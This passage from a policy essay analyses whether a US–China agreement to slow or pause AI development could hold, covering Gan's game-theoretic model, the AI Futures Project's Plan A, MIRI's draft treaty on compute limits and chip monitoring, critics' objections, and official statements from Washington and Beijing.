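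Part of the disagreement is real, because the desire for a truce affects how much governments will spend to police it. The governments in Gan's model care only about average results, whereas Goldstein and Salib assume that countries dread losing. If this dread lowers the value of a race between equals from 1 to 0.8, Gan's formulas imply that an agreement that would have held until month 12.4 holds until about month 17. However, Gan assigns a value of 0.6 to waiting while the rival advances. If dread pushed the value of a race below that, neither country would believe the other's threat to restart, and the agreement would fail.

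Unequal prospects also damage the agreement in Gan's model. If the leader expects 60% rather than half of the control that a race would bring, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. The follower is then the one tempted to cheat, because it gains less from cooperating. A growing lead could therefore give each side a different reason to quit, while also giving the leader more time to respond. Gan does not connect these effects, so his model can't show whether a growing lead helps or harms an agreement on balance.

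Some American analysts want the United States to extend its lead before negotiating. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead would buy time to manage risks and increase American leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expects the side falling behind to want a deal more than the side in front does. A longer lead might therefore make Beijing more willing to negotiate and Washington less willing.

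### Plan A and the MIRI draft

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, pause in 2035 when AI systems match the best human experts, and start again in 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. The plan would also require companies to publish how they train their models.

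The group thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, reports that the group estimates a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower needs only a year, partly because reaching the level at which its rival stopped is an easier task.

Kokotajlo expects computing power to keep growing, so a deal that collapsed after some years would leave the world worse off than before it. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore provides that, if the deal breaks down, each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal, knowing that the other could retaliate. If this worked, it would reverse the growth in computing power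 that shortens Gan's response window, but only after someone had noticed the breakout and decided to act.

The plan also assumes that the deal won't last indefinitely. Alexander calls its collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, citing New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran. The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo compares the daily contact the plan would require to American and Soviet cooperation during the Second World War. That cooperation shows how closely rivals can work together while they are afraid, but most of it ended within two years of victory.

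In a draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose stopping progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's r1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

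The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better algorithms, which a limit on computing power alone would not stop. They accept that the agreement would give up the American technological lead. They think an American pause without China would gain only about six months, and that a deal between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

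### Objections to the plans

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, and the president and Xi "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees. The critic doubts that either government would put its most valuable investments at a rival's mercy on those terms.

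The critic also thinks governments might use the power to destroy data centres for purposes other than stopping dangerous AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' stock. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. Kokotajlo replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited proposals for a better one. He conceded that his argument for why China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't recognise that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

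In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any version of Plan A would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. The plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Grieco's argument about relative gains raises the same problem.

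Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried more about algorithms. One argued that published research would probably lead someone to a method so efficient that controls on large data centres no longer mattered. The project answered that Plan A does try to slow such research. Another reader pointed out that if both governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run it in secret. The MIRI draft has the same problem, because inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a few researchers with an idea.

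### What Washington and Beijing say about the race

In September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His position is that of the developer in the earlier example, who builds because it expects its rival to build. It leaves open what Washington would do if China offered to stop and let inspectors check. In a November speech in New York, he defended the new dialogue with Beijing but warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

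The American government is also trying to preserve its lead. Bessent told a House committee in September that it was "very important" to keep other countries from getting the most advanced chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence, The Straits Times reported.

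In Gan's model, such controls would lengthen the response window slightly. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. So guarding methods would help more than withholding chips, at least for cuts of these sizes. But controls may also push the follower to rely on itself. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in six months, too quickly for an agreement at Gan's usual monitoring cost. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

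Some Chinese commentators also cite the rival's ambitions as a reason to press on. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said China was so committed to AI leadership because it would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen summit was milder but promised no slowdown.

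In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing rejects the idea of a race. Xiao argues that this framing rewards speed over safety and makes any cooperative step look like a concession. It also encourages each government to treat the other's precautions as hostile moves, and a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic for now and proposes smaller steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. None of these would require either country to give up a lead.
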